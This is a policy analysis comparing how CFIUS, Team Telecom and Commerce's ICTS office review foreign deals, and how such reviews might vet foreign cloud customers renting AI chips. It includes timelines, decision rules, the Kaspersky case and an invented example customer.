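More than one body can review the same deal. A foreign company that buys an American carrier may need both a clearance from CFIUS and the FCC's approval to transfer the carrier's licenses. In December 2018, for example, CFIUS cleared T-Mobile's merger with Sprint, and Team Telecom told the FCC it had no objection. One section of the Justice Department works on both kinds of case, which helps the government avoid contradictory demands, but the company still goes through two processes.

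The boundary between CFIUS and the ICTS office is clearer. Commerce will not continue an ICTS review of a transaction that CFIUS is reviewing or has reviewed. Some commenters wanted this exclusion to cover any transaction by a company with a CFIUS mitigation agreement. Commerce refused and limited it to the specific transaction that went through CFIUS, because otherwise a foreign owner could get approval for an investment and then use the American company for harmful technology dealings that CFIUS had never considered.

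The same principle would make sense for cloud customers. Suppose CFIUS approves a Gulf fund's minority stake in an American data-center company, and a year later the fund's AI subsidiary wants to rent 5,000 chips there. CFIUS would have reviewed what the fund could learn or influence as an investor, so its approval would have little bearing on what the subsidiary might build.

CFIUS can clear a deal if other laws deal adequately with its concerns, but it can't rely on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which underlies the ICTS process. It therefore can't approve a risky purchase on the grounds that Commerce could use its ICTS powers later. It does seem able to rely on export controls, so if Congress put cloud vetting into export-control law, CFIUS might be able to leave some concerns about a provider's foreign customers to BIS.

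### Could any of them reach a cloud customer now?

CFIUS could review a few customers who get more than computing time. Its rules treat some long-term leases as acquisitions if the tenant makes substantially all the decisions about a business, as an owner would. A foreign company that took over running an entire data-center business might meet that test. The real-estate rules could cover one that leased a building near a military base, and the investment rules could cover one that received shares in the provider along with its contract.

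Team Telecom has even less basis for reviewing foreign cloud customers. Large cloud companies own undersea cables and apply to the FCC to land them, so Team Telecom's agencies can ask about those companies' networks and owners. But their customers aren't applicants, and the FCC may choose to refer other types of cases only if someone has filed an application with it.

The ICTS rules come closest to covering foreign cloud customers. They apply to the "use" of technology as well as its sale, and they count an end user as a party to a transaction. But they are aimed at foreign suppliers, and Commerce has clarified that its definition of importing excludes exports. If a Chinese developer resold its rented capacity to Americans, or offered them an app built on the model it had trained, it would become a supplier and Commerce could act.

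The 2024 rule might also cover some cloud customers, because it treats a company as a supplier if it "operates, manages, maintains, repairs, updates, or services" the technology. A customer who rents bare servers and runs all the software on them could arguably be operating them. But the wording seems meant for contractors who look after equipment that others depend on, and a court might not accept such a broad reading.

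The narrowest limits are in the executive order, which the President can change. The emergency-powers act is broader and covers both exports and imports of property in which a foreigner has an interest. Executive Order 13984, the basis for Commerce's customer-identification proposal, relies on the same act. A president could therefore probably create a review of foreign cloud customers without new legislation, although companies might challenge it in court.

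### Choosing a trigger for cloud accounts

Each existing review process depends on a recognizable event to start it: a deal, a license application, or the appearance of a supplier with ties to an adversary. Several events involving a cloud account could also trigger a review, but each has a fairly obvious workaround.

| Possible trigger | Who would know first | Likely way around it |
|---|---|---|
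| A foreign customer opens an account | Provider | Rent through a reseller or a local partner |
| A customer asks for computing power above a limit | Provider | Split the request among several providers |
| A customer starts a large training run | Customer; the provider may be able to infer it | Describe the work as something else |
| A customer gets a new owner | Customer | Fail to report the change |

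A request for computing power looks like the best trigger for a review, since it comes before the customer can use the chips. The amount that triggers a review could be lower for customers with owners in countries of concern. A change of ownership would need to be a second trigger.

A threshold based on computing power goes against the approach Commerce took in the ICTS rules. In 2024 Commerce removed thresholds such as one million users or one million units sold, arguing that numbers are a poor measure of risk and that hostile companies could keep their dealings just below them. Both objections apply to rented chips, but a cloud review would be hard to run without a threshold. If a provider had a million foreign customers and one in a thousand needed a review, the agencies would receive 1,000 cases from that provider alone, almost three times the number of filings CFIUS assessed in 2025.

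The provider would also be a better filer than the customer, because American courts can reach it, it will probably file many times, and it has something to lose if it serves the wrong customer. A safe harbor might persuade providers to file doubtful cases voluntarily by protecting them from later penalties, as long as they had passed on what they knew about the customer.

To find a customer who had split a request among five providers, an agency would still need reports on smaller rentals from all five and would have to match the customers' names, including those of resellers' customers.

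## How agencies assess risk and reach a shared decision

Officials reviewing a case have to judge how dangerous the foreign company is and agree on what to do about it. CFIUS, Team Telecom and the ICTS office assess risk in fairly similar ways but settle disagreements very differently. The rules for settling disagreements could matter as much as the evidence to the outcome of a foreign cloud customer's case.

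### A case at CFIUS

Suppose a foreign company wants to buy an American maker of infrared sensors and files a notice with CFIUS. The Treasury Department runs the case with a co-lead agency, normally one that knows the business. For military sensors, that would probably be the Defense Department. Other members can make their own inquiries, but the White House's *Further Amendment of Executive Order 11858* (2008) allows them to contact the companies only through the lead agency or in its presence. This should spare the companies from answering similar questions from nine agencies.

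The Director of National Intelligence analyzes the threat from the buyer. Section 721 of the *Defense Production Act of 1950*, as amended, requires the Director to include the views of the relevant intelligence agencies and identify any known gaps in what they have collected. The Director is a nonvoting member of CFIUS and has no role in policy, which makes it harder for an agency that wants to block or save a deal to shape the intelligence in its favor.

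If the Office of the Director of National Intelligence has already analyzed every foreign party to a deal in the past 12 months, it can send CFIUS basic threat information instead of a full analysis. A cloud review could use the same shortcut for frequent customers.

### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

CFIUS must do a risk-based analysis before it can suspend a deal, impose conditions or refer the case to the President. The Treasury Department regulation *Risk-based analysis* also calls for credible evidence of the risk. The analysis must cover threat, vulnerabilities and consequences, and CFIUS publishes definitions of these terms.

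Threat depends on whether the foreign party intends to harm national security and can do so. The sensor maker's buyer would be a threat if it had close ties to a hostile military and the engineers to use what it bought.

Vulnerabilities are the extent to which the nature of the American business exposes national security to harm. For example, the sensor maker might hold secret designs or be the Army's only supplier.

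Consequences are the effects on national security that could reasonably result if the foreign party exploited those vulnerabilities. Here, a foreign army might copy the sensors, or the American army might run short of them.

A risk is serious only when all three parts are present. A hostile buyer could do little harm with a chain of bakeries, and a friendly buyer might not want to misuse the sensors. But the definitions include no formula for combining the parts and no score above which CFIUS must act, so two agencies can accept the same evidence and still disagree about how serious the risk is.

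In July 2026, CFIUS published a chart that gives companies a better idea of what it looks for. The chart, reproduced in Simpson Thacher's law-firm alert *CFIUS Issues New Risk Matrix and Mitigation Guidance* (2026), applies the committee's analysis to eight kinds of risk, including technology transfer, cybersecurity, personal data and closeness to government sites. CFIUS staff warn that the chart is only illustrative and that the committee may reach a different view in any given case.

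### How CFIUS settles disagreements

A single member of CFIUS can prolong a case. If one agency tells the chair after the initial review that it believes the deal still threatens national security, the committee must open an investigation. Deals that involve control by a foreign government, and some deals for critical infrastructure, also go to investigation unless Treasury and the lead agency jointly decide that there is no danger. In 2025, 207 notices led to 114 investigations, according to the Congressional Research Service. That total doesn't show how many investigations were opened because one agency objected.

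An agency that objects to a deal must recommend that the committee suspend it, refer it to the President or impose conditions, and must contribute to the risk analysis behind that recommendation. If the members can't reach consensus, those who prefer a different course must justify it in writing. An agency that wants conditions must also give the committee a written statement of the risk and get the committee's approval before anyone raises those conditions with the companies. These requirements probably discourage vague objections, though they add paperwork to every hard case.

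When CFIUS clears a notice, the chair and the head of the lead agency certify to congressional leaders and the relevant committees that no unresolved national security concerns remain. They may delegate the signature, but not to anyone below an assistant secretary.

CFIUS must send a case to the President if it recommends a prohibition, if it can't decide whether to recommend one, or if it wants the President to decide. In December 2024, for example, the members failed to agree on Nippon Steel's bid for U.S. Steel and passed the case to President Biden, who blocked the deal in January 2025. President Trump later reversed that order. CFIUS doesn't need a voting rule because the President can break any deadlock, but this arrangement would not work for a committee that referred a few cases a day instead of a few a year.

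### Team Telecom's vote

After the FCC refers an application to Team Telecom, the Attorney General, as chair, may put one of the three members (Justice, Defense or Homeland Security) in charge of the case. The Director of National Intelligence supplies a threat assessment, as in CFIUS reviews. Senior officials from the three departments then look for a recommendation they can all support. If they disagree, they can settle the matter by voting.

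If they fail to agree, the heads of the three departments decide by majority vote, and the Attorney General breaks a tie. With three members, a tie could happen only if one of them didn't vote or the President added a fourth. The tie-break therefore matters less than Justice's other powers as chair, which include deciding when an applicant's answers are complete.

The advisers, such as State, Treasury and Commerce, can formally object only to recommendations to deny an application, revoke a license, or attach conditions beyond the standard ones. If an adviser objects, senior officials from the members and advisers must confer, and if they can't agree, the heads of their agencies take over. If the heads still disagree, only the three members vote. The chair must then notify the President at least 15 days before the FCC receives the recommendation, so that the President has time to intervene.

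The FCC doesn't have to follow Team Telecom's recommendation, which can oppose only part of a proposal. In June 2020, Team Telecom advised the FCC to reject the Pacific Light undersea cable's connection to Hong Kong, but did not oppose its links to Taiwan and the Philippines. A cloud review could likewise allow a customer some of the computing power it requested, or limit the customer to certain data centers.

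Before 2020, a disagreement could stop a case. The law-firm advisory *President Trump Formalizes Team Telecom Process for Reviewing Foreign Investments* (Bressie, 2020) gives the example of China Mobile, whose application for a carrier license was under review for eight years. Bressie expected majority voting to reduce the risk of stalemate and to produce more recommendations to deny or revoke licenses, because the security agencies could now outvote the economic ones. As a lawyer for telecommunications companies, Bressie had reason to dislike that outcome, but the prediction follows fairly directly from giving the vote to Justice, Defense and Homeland Security alone.

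### The ICTS office and the Kaspersky ban

The June 2024 ban on Kaspersky was the ICTS office's first final determination. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination* (2024) covers the company's cybersecurity and antivirus software, along with its affiliates, subsidiaries and parent companies. The dates below come mostly from a law-firm alert, Morrison Foerster's *Commerce Issues First-Ever ICTS "Final Determination" Banning Kaspersky Cybersecurity Products* (2024).

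| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| August 25, 2021 | The Justice Department refers Kaspersky to Commerce |
| May 25, 2022 | Commerce subpoenas the company's documents |
| October 5, 2023 | Commerce sends Kaspersky an initial determination that proposes a ban |
| January 3, 2024 | Kaspersky disputes the findings and offers mitigation measures |
| June 24, 2024 | Commerce publishes the final determination |
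| July 20, 2024 | The ban on new agreements with Americans takes effect |
| September 29, 2024 | The ban on updates and resale takes effect |

Commerce drew on Kaspersky's own documents, unclassified information from other agencies and public sources. The company's majority owner and chief executive was a Russian citizen living in Russia, and a Russian company held the rights to the software. Russian law obliges such companies to cooperate with the country's intelligence services. The American branch belonged to a British holding company, but its ultimate parent was in Moscow.

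The second part of Commerce's case concerned the software itself. Antivirus programs need deep and constant access to a computer to work. Commerce concluded that Kaspersky's employees could use this access to pass Americans' data to the Russian government, install malicious software or withhold updates that customers needed. It didn't dispute that the product worked well as antivirus software.

Kaspersky replied that it stored data about individual users on servers outside Russia, and it offered to change its American operations and staffing. Commerce answered that staff in Russia could still reach the systems remotely and that the company's leaders could change its privacy policies at will. The published version leaves out parts of Kaspersky's offer as confidential, so outsiders can't fully judge whether Commerce was right to reject it.

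Kaspersky also complained that Commerce had based its decision on politics and theoretical concerns. The decision did rest more on what the company could do than on proof of what it had done. But the ICTS rules let Commerce act on an "undue or unacceptable" risk, so it didn't have to wait for an attack. Agencies reviewing cloud customers would also have to choose between acting on risk and requiring proof of past misuse. If they required proof, they would approve almost every new company, including a shell company set up the week before.

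The ICTS criteria in the Federal Register cover mostly the same factors as CFIUS's threat, vulnerability and consequence, though the ICTS rules do not use those terms. The criteria include the foreign adversary's control over the supplier, the past statements and actions of both, the technology's capabilities, the supplier's customers, and the severity and likelihood of the harm. Kaspersky's ties to Russia correspond to the threat, its access to computers to the vulnerability, and data theft or sabotage to the consequence.

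Commerce consulted nine agencies before the initial determination and again before the final one, which all nine approved. The rules then required the Secretary to seek consensus on the final decision. Under the current rules, the Secretary seeks the agencies' concurrence and may treat 14 days of silence as agreement. An objection must come from a deputy secretary or an official of equivalent or higher rank, which should screen out minor complaints. The rule that made this change includes no procedure for resolving objections, so a serious dispute would presumably go to the White House.

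Some companies and trade groups asked Commerce to require an earlier vote among the agencies and to send disagreements to the President. Commerce declined to require consensus before an initial determination. If a company doesn't respond to the initial determination within 30 days, the Secretary may go straight to a final decision without the second consultation.

The ban was one of several government measures against Kaspersky. The Department of Homeland Security had ordered federal agencies to remove its products in 2017, and the FCC had put the company on a list of security threats in 2022. On the day Commerce published the ban, it also published an order adding Kaspersky companies to the Entity List, which restricts exports to listed companies.

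A different group of agencies controls that list. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions to the Entity List* (2024) describes an End-User Review Committee, chaired by Commerce, with officials from State, Defense, Energy and sometimes Treasury. The committee can add a company by majority vote. In some ways it is closer to what a cloud review would need than any of the three bodies, because it already judges whether particular foreign companies should receive American technology.

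### An invented cloud customer

A hypothetical cloud rental can illustrate how the risk analysis would work. Orlin Robotics, an invented company based in Singapore, wants to rent 4,000 H100 chips for six months to train a vision model for warehouse robots. It orders them through a reseller in Malaysia, which has an account with an American cloud provider. The chips are in Texas. Orlin's founder is a Chinese citizen who personally owns 60 percent of the company.

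The order comes to about 63 million TPP, more than five times the limit in the November 2026 rule on remote access, although that rule doesn't seem to apply to chips in Texas. At 40 percent of their top speed, the chips could perform this many operations in six months:

4,000 × 989 trillion × 0.4 × 15.6 million seconds ≈ 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>

That is nearly 80 times as many as were used to train GPT-3. It is far more than most robotics start-ups need, but not an absurd amount for an ambitious one.

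No single agency would have everything it needed to judge the request.

| Information | Part of the analysis | Who would probably have it |
|---|---|---|
| The founder's links to the Chinese government or military | Threat | Intelligence agencies |
| Past smuggling, hacking or export violations | Threat | Justice, Homeland Security, Commerce |
| Suspicious payments and links to sanctioned companies | Threat | Treasury |
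| The name of the company behind the reseller's order | Threat and vulnerability | Reseller; perhaps the cloud provider |
| How the chips are connected and what the provider can monitor | Vulnerability | Cloud provider |
| What a model trained on that much computing power could do | Consequence | Commerce, Energy's national laboratories |
| The military value of such a model | Consequence | Defense |
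| How Singapore and Malaysia would react to a refusal | None; it bears on the final decision | State |

Suppose the intelligence agencies find that the founder also owns a company in Shenzhen that sells drone software to the Chinese military. This is good evidence of capability and some evidence of intent. The agencies may not know whether Orlin shares staff or code with the Shenzhen company, and they should say so in the threat analysis. If they find only that two of Orlin's engineers studied at a Chinese university with military contracts, the evidence of a threat is weak.

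Vulnerability is harder to apply. The CFIUS definition covers weaknesses in the American business, and the reseller is one because it stands between the provider and the real user. But Orlin could do harm without damaging the provider or stealing from it, by training a model in Texas, downloading it and giving it to the drone company. The technology-transfer category in the CFIUS chart comes closest to this, but it concerns technology and know-how that an American business owns or develops, and Orlin would be making its own model. A cloud review would need a broader definition that includes the usefulness of the rented computing power.

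The consequences of the rental depend on what Orlin could get elsewhere. A vision model for warehouses might help a drone recognize vehicles, and the Defense Department could estimate how much. If free models already recognize vehicles nearly as well, or if Orlin could rent similar chips from a provider outside American control, the rental adds little danger even if Orlin is hostile.

The agencies have a reasonable case for refusing the order or attaching strict conditions if the Shenzhen company is involved, and should probably approve it otherwise. But they would have nothing to analyze until they learned that Orlin was the customer, and at the start only the reseller might know that. A joint committee would help with everything else in the table, but it would not help the agencies identify the customer.

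Suppose Justice and Defense want to refuse Orlin, while Commerce and State would rather allow the rental with conditions, because a refusal would annoy Singapore and send business to foreign providers. Under CFIUS's rules, all four agencies have a vote, and the matter goes to the President if they can't settle it. Under Team Telecom's rules, Justice and Defense can carry a vote for refusal, while Commerce and State can only object and have the President notified. Under the ICTS rules, Commerce can propose the conditions it prefers, and Justice and Defense would have to object at the deputy-secretary level. On the same evidence, Orlin is most likely to be approved under the ICTS rules and least likely under Team Telecom's.

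### What the other agencies add

The clearest benefit of sharing a decision is that one agency may know something another doesn't. Commerce had the power to ban Kaspersky, but the case started with a referral from Justice. The Agriculture Department now joins CFIUS reviews of deals that involve farmland, food or agricultural biotechnology, and the committee consults other departments, such as Transportation and Health and Human Services, as needed. A cloud review could likewise bring in, for example, a health agency when a foreign customer wanted to train a model on biological data.

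Agencies that share expertise may still lack enough technical knowledge. According to CFIUS, Treasury set up its own Office of Research and Analysis in 2025, with scientists, engineers and data specialists, to study foreign investments. Treasury may have found that borrowing experts from other CFIUS members was too slow or unreliable. If Treasury needs its own engineers after 50 years of chairing CFIUS, the agency in charge of a cloud review should plan to hire some from the start.

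A mixed committee can also balance trade against security, although its chair strongly influences that balance. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found that Treasury, which chairs CFIUS, defined threats narrowly. Treasury looked mainly at export-controlled technology, classified contracts and specific damaging intelligence about the buyer. Officials in some security agencies wanted a broader definition that included matters such as critical infrastructure. The auditors also found that the committee was reluctant to open investigations for fear of discouraging investment.

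Bressie made almost the opposite complaint about Team Telecom. Because Justice chairs it and the economic agencies can only advise, Bressie expected reviews to favor restrictions and enforcement over new infrastructure and innovation. Both criticisms are old, and Congress has strengthened CFIUS considerably since 2005. But they suggest that a cloud committee led by Treasury or Commerce would approve more customers than one led by Justice, even if the same agencies took part.

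### Responsibility and duplicated work

When many agencies take part in a decision, senior officials may not feel responsible for it. In January 2006, CFIUS cleared Dubai Ports World's plan to take over operations at six American ports. When the deal became a national controversy a few weeks later, Treasury Secretary John Snow and Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld both said they had learned of the approval only afterward. Lower-level officials in their departments had handled the review. The following year, Congress passed the law that requires senior officials to sign the certification.

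Requiring a senior official to sign each decision would be hard to copy for cloud customers. An assistant secretary can sign for a few hundred investments a year, but is unlikely to read the files on thousands of rentals. A cloud review would have to let junior officials approve routine cases and reserve senior approval for large orders or customers whose ownership raises doubts. It could still make one agency accountable for each decision.

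Duplicated requests are a more common problem. Justice, Defense and Homeland Security sit on both CFIUS and Team Telecom, yet the Justice Department describes the two reviews as independent. Bressie called the duplication needless and reported that Justice would refuse to clear a deal at CFIUS until Team Telecom had finished reviewing it. One agency could therefore use the slower Team Telecom review to delay the faster CFIUS review.

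The White House order that governs CFIUS partly guards against this kind of leverage. It lets members question companies under their other legal powers but forbids them to trade one power for another. For example, the Defense Department may not offer to drop its objection to a purchase if the company accepts worse terms on an unrelated contract. A cloud review would need a similar rule because several of its members would also be large customers of the cloud providers.

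It would also have to fit with export licensing. If Orlin wanted chips in both Texas and Malaysia, the Malaysian data center might need a license from BIS while the new committee reviewed the Texas rental. Unless BIS and the committee shared a file, the provider and the reseller would have to explain the founder's shareholdings twice, and they could get different answers about the same customer.

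## How long reviews take

The legal deadlines cover only part of a company's wait for an answer, and at CFIUS the countdown can stop for months or start over.

### CFIUS on paper and in practice

CFIUS has 30 days to answer a declaration. A notice gets a 45-day review and, if the committee needs longer, an investigation of up to 45 more days. In extraordinary circumstances CFIUS can extend an investigation by 15 days, which it did for eight notices in 2025. A case that goes to the President can take another 15 days.

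The times CFIUS reported for 2025 are very close to these limits. They exclude days when a lapse in government funding paused the deadlines.

| Type of case | Legal limit | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | 30 days | 30.1 days | 30 days |
| Notice closed in review | 45 days | 45.4 days | 45 days |
| Notice closed in investigation | 90 days in all | 82.8 days | 91 days |

Some figures slightly exceed the limit because a deadline that falls on a weekend or holiday moves to the next business day. A median of 91 days means that at least half of the investigations lasted until the deadline. Even the easier cases usually took all the time available, so the deadline seems to determine how long a case takes. A shorter deadline for cloud customers might therefore speed up the harmless cases.

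CFIUS starts counting review time only when it accepts a filing. Companies usually send a draft notice first, and in 2025 the staff took an average of 5.35 business days to comment on the draft and another 3.44 to accept the final version. They took almost seven calendar days to accept a declaration. A company may also need several weeks beforehand to collect the ownership records and business details that go into a notice.

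CFIUS says it cleared 67 percent of transactions in the first period, which is 30 days for a declaration or the first 45 days for a notice. But it cleared only 92 declarations and at most 90 notices without an investigation, or at most 52 percent of the 347 filings. CFIUS probably counted each deal once, however many times the parties filed. If so, a deal that spent 90 days under one notice and won clearance 40 days into the next could count as cleared in the first period.

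Filing a declaration, the short form, can also lengthen the wait. If CFIUS responds by asking for a notice, as it did for about a quarter of declarations in 2025, the time limits for the two filings add up to 120 days, plus the time to prepare the notice. Cozen O'Connor's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), a law-firm alert, therefore suggests that declarations help with low-risk deals but may only add time when a deal raises clear security questions.

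### Withdrawing and refiling

When the time for an investigation is about to run out, the companies can ask to withdraw their notice and file it again. If CFIUS agrees, a new review begins once they refile. In 2025 companies withdrew 61 of the 207 notices, 58 of them after an investigation had begun, and filed again in 51 cases.

Companies usually refiled because CFIUS had told them the deal posed a security risk and they wanted more time to consider the committee's conditions. Refiling helps both sides. Without it, the committee would have to clear the deal, impose conditions or send it to the President by the deadline, and the companies might lose a deal that another month of talks could have saved.

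Suppose the foreign buyer of an infrared-sensor maker reaches day 90 without agreeing on conditions, then withdraws and refiles at once. The second notice can take as long as the first:

| Step | Days | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| First review | 45 | 45 |
| First investigation | 45 | 90 |
| Second review, after refiling | 45 | 135 |
| Second investigation | 45 | 180 |
| Extension in extraordinary circumstances | 15 | 195 |
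| Decision by the President | 15 | 210 |

Most refiled cases end before the last two steps, but 180 days is a realistic wait for a difficult deal. That figure excludes the time spent on drafting, on the staff's comments and on waiting for CFIUS to accept each notice. The committee's averages don't show the full wait because they count the two notices as separate cases.

Refiling is common enough that companies have to plan for it. They withdrew about 24 percent of all notices during the investigation from 2016 to 2025, and 28 percent in 2025.

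### Funding lapses

CFIUS's deadlines stop when Congress lets a member agency's funding lapse, a pause lawyers call tolling. Three lapses affected notices filed in 2025. The first closed much of the government from October 1 to November 12, 2025, and the second affected Treasury and several other members from January 31 to February 3, 2026. The third lasted from February 14 to April 30, 2026, and affected only parts of the Department of Homeland Security, but the deadlines still stopped because the department is a CFIUS member.

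The three lapses add up to 123 days. If CFIUS had accepted the sensor buyer's first notice in mid-August 2025, and the buyer had refiled in late December, the case would have run into all of them:

180 + 43 + 4 + 76 = 303 days

The buyer could have waited until mid-June 2026 for a process nominally limited to 90 days. Agencies kept working on cases where they could, so some companies probably got an answer before the deadlines. Wiley's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* (2026), another law-firm alert, finds that clearance rates stayed near historic averages, but it links the eight extensions to pressure from the lapses.

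A joint review of cloud customers would have the same weakness. Congress funds departments through separate bills, so each agency added to the review is another whose funding could lapse and hold up every case. For example, a budget dispute over border security could stop a Norwegian laboratory from renting chips. The law creating the review could reduce these delays by letting the remaining members carry on, or by letting small rentals go ahead during a lapse.

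### Team Telecom

Team Telecom had no binding deadline before 2020. China Mobile, a carrier owned by the Chinese state, applied for an international Section 214 authorization in September 2011. The executive branch recommended denial in July 2018, nearly seven years later, and the FCC denied the application in May 2019.

The delay inconvenienced China Mobile but did little harm to security, because the company couldn't offer the service while it waited. Such a delay is much harder to justify when an applicant turns out to be harmless, because that applicant has lost years of business with no benefit to security.

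Executive Order 13913 now gives Team Telecom 120 days for an initial review and, if the standard conditions would not deal with the risk, up to 90 more for a secondary assessment. The total of 210 days is more than twice the limit for a CFIUS notice. The 120 days start only when the Attorney General judges the applicant's answers complete. If the applicant fails to answer a later question, Team Telecom can extend the review period or recommend that the FCC dismiss the application.

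That took more than seven months for Telecom Italia Sparkle. The whole process is easier to time in T-Mobile's purchase of a 50 percent stake in the fiber provider Metronet, through a joint venture with the investment firm KKR.

The FCC asked for public comments on the T-Mobile and Metronet deal on September 20, 2024. Team Telecom approved part of it, with conditions, in a June 5, 2025 filing, according to Communications Daily's *Metronet Agrees to Take Security Steps as Part of T-Mobile Deal* (2025). That was 258 days after the public notice. The FCC gave its own approval in July, according to RCR Wireless' *'A stronger T-Mobile'* (2025). That was nearly ten months after the notice.

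If Team Telecom's clock had started with the public notice, both of its review periods would have ended in mid-April, so the clock must have started later or Team Telecom must have extended it. Some of the time went into agreeing on security commitments for Metronet's network. Ten months is still a long time for a fiber company whose new part-owner already operated one of the country's largest mobile networks, though it is far less than China Mobile waited.

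Team Telecom is now reviewing T-Mobile again, this time over its plan to buy half of the Oak Hill joint venture for $2 billion, according to Law360's *Team Telecom Probing T-Mobile's Plan To Buy Fiber Co. Stake*. The Justice Department told the FCC on August 7, 2026, that the review had begun, Broadband Breakfast reported. If the 120-day review period started that day, it ends in early December, and a secondary assessment could last until early March 2027.

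The review may not delay T-Mobile's fiber joint venture at all. BriefGlance's *T-Mobile Accelerates Fiber Expansion Through $2.7 Billion Joint Venture Strategy* gives the first half of 2027 as the planned closing date. A large company that knows about the review in advance can fit it into a schedule that is already long.

### The 180-day limit at the ICTS office

The ICTS rules in force during the Kaspersky case gave the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to reach a final determination after accepting a referral and starting the review. The Secretary could extend the deadline with a written finding that more time was necessary.

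The Secretary of Commerce can extend the limit without anyone else's agreement, so it works more like a target. Kaspersky's case took 1,034 days from the Justice Department's referral to the published ban, almost six times the limit. The official count could be lower, because Commerce may not have accepted the referral immediately. But the last stage alone, from the initial determination to the final one, took 263 days, which is longer than the limit for the whole review.

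Later cases could go faster now that Commerce has worked out the procedure. But unlike China Mobile, Kaspersky could keep selling the software under review in the United States while it waited, so if Commerce was right about the danger, Americans were exposed to it for almost three years. A cloud review would have the same problem if it let customers rent chips until it reached a decision.

Commerce wrote its connected-vehicle rule much faster, publishing the final version less than 11 months after it asked for initial comments in March 2024. Carmakers therefore knew what the government would allow well before the first bans applied. When many cases are similar, writing one rule to cover them can take less time than reviewing a single difficult company.

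### The Known Investor Program

Treasury's plan to collect investors' information in advance grew out of President Trump's America First Investment Policy of February 2025. The policy called for a fast-track process, based on "objective standards", for investment from certain allied and partner countries, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn (2026).

Treasury announced the Known Investor Program in May 2025 and tried it out on a sample of frequent filers from different countries. In February 2026, the Treasury Department's *Request for Information Pertaining to the CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026) set out 15 proposed eligibility criteria. An investor would have to meet all of them, including these:

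- It has submitted at least three separate deals to CFIUS in the past three years and expects to submit another within 12 months.
- CFIUS has not notified it in the past five years of a material false statement or a material breach of a mitigation agreement.
- Neither its headquarters nor its parent's is in an adversary country, a list that includes China and Russia.
- No adversary government, and no company or person on certain US sanctions and export-control lists, owns more than 10 percent of it or can appoint a director.
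- No other company based in an adversary country, and no citizen of one, owns more than 25 percent of it.
- None of its directors or officers is a citizen of an adversary country or mainly located in one.

These tests are quite strict. A Canadian pension fund would fail if one director was a Chinese citizen who had lived in Toronto for 30 years. Another criterion excludes investors that knowingly use equipment from companies on the Entity List or two similar lists. As written, it could rule out a European fund with a few Huawei routers in its offices.

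An investor that passes would answer a long questionnaire about its owners, managers, funds, business and links to foreign governments. It would have to name everyone with an economic or voting interest above 5 percent. The program requires much more information than a typical CFIUS filing, according to Pillsbury, which expects frequent filers from low-risk countries to benefit most.

CFIUS would still review every deal under its own risk analysis, and joining the Known Investor Program would not guarantee approval. According to Cleary Trade Watch's *Treasury Seeks Public Input on CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026), a law-firm article, the program is not currently expected to change the legal deadlines. Because the committee would already know the investor, it could ask fewer questions and perhaps finish more cases without an investigation. It would still have to study the American business,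 which is different each time.

The fast-track program for foreign investment was still a pilot in August 2026, according to Cozen O'Connor. *US expects to introduce fast-track foreign investment next year, official says* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that an official expected to introduce it in 2027. Treasury has not yet shown how many days the program saves, and the pilot's participants were already among the investors Treasury knew best.

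### The argument over speed

People who want faster CFIUS reviews can cite its approval rate. The Treasury Department says that over the past five years the committee approved about 70 percent of transactions in the first phase and more than 90 percent in all. Most investors therefore wait for an approval they were likely to get. Meanwhile, a start-up with four months of cash left might run out of money before a foreign investor is allowed to pay.

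Treasury's request for comments covers several possible changes, including shorter reviews for repeat or first-time filers, lighter treatment for some industries or kinds of investor, and help for young companies. Treasury also asked how CFIUS should change the way it negotiates conditions. Changes there may be the most promising, because most withdrawals happen while companies are considering conditions. If CFIUS could propose its terms on day 50 instead of day 80, it might avoid a refiling, which would save far more time than cutting a week from the first review.

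There are also good reasons for reviews to take time. The safe harbor leaves the government little chance to correct a mistake after CFIUS clears a deal. The Director of National Intelligence has up to 30 of the first 45 days to analyze the threat, and a shorter review would mean either less intelligence work or a decision made before the analysis was ready. The few dangerous deals are also the most likely to have complicated ownership.

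In 2018, Congress lengthened CFIUS's first review from 30 days to 45. In 2017, the last full year under the old limit, 73 percent of notices went on to an investigation, and companies withdrew 30 percent of all notices during that stage. By 2019, those shares had fallen to 49 and 13 percent. The extra 15 days probably let CFIUS finish many ordinary cases that would otherwise have needed an investigation.

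The comparison is imperfect because Chinese investment in the United States also fell sharply in those years, which left the committee with fewer difficult cases. By 2022, under the same deadlines, the share of notices withdrawn during an investigation was back at 30 percent. Still, these figures are a reason not to simply shorten a deadline, because agencies that can't finish in time will ask for a second round, and the customer may wait longer.

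### Which cloud contracts could wait

The effect of a review on a cloud customer depends mostly on how far ahead it plans. The times below are rough.

| Contract | Time between the decision to rent and the first use | Room for a 90-day review? |
|---|---|---|
| A data center built for one large tenant | A year or more | Yes, during construction |
| Thousands of chips for a planned training run | Several weeks to several months | Sometimes, if the customer files early |
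| More chips for a product that suddenly becomes popular | Hours or days | No |
| A short experiment, or replacements for chips that fail | Minutes or hours | No |

The contracts that could wait for a review are mostly the largest, which the government also has the most reason to examine. A foreign developer that contracts for a building full of chips due next year could go through something like a CFIUS investigation without being delayed. A review would do the most damage to small, urgent rentals, which usually pose less risk.

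Orlin Robotics, the invented company that wants 4,000 H100s for six months, is in the middle. A 90-day review would last half as long as the rental, and a refiled case could last as long as the whole of it. If the provider kept the chips idle in the meantime, at an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, the lost rent would be considerable:

4,000 × $2 × 24 hours × 90 days ≈ $17 million

In practice the provider would rent the chips to someone else, and Orlin would go to the back of the line or look for a provider abroad. The agencies could reduce the damage by letting Orlin file while still negotiating the contract, as companies do with mergers. They could also let it start with a few hundred chips during the review. CFIUS sometimes does something roughly similar by imposing interim protections while it reviews a deal, as it did for two notices filed in 2025.

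Allowing access before a review ends is safer for a rental than for a purchase in one respect, because a provider can cut off a customer in minutes, while a forced sale of a company can take months. But the provider can't take back a model that the customer has already trained and downloaded. The chip limit during a review should therefore be low enough that the review ends before the customer can finish the work that worries the agencies.

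For repeat customers, such as a Japanese carmaker that rents chips every week, advance clearance is probably better than a faster review of each order. The agencies could check the company once, approve it for a year up to a certain amount of computing power, and require it to report any change of ownership.

The Known Investor Program is a useful model for the ownership questions, but known investors still have to file each deal and wait for an answer. A cloud version would have to let known customers order chips without asking again, or the clearance would be of little use.

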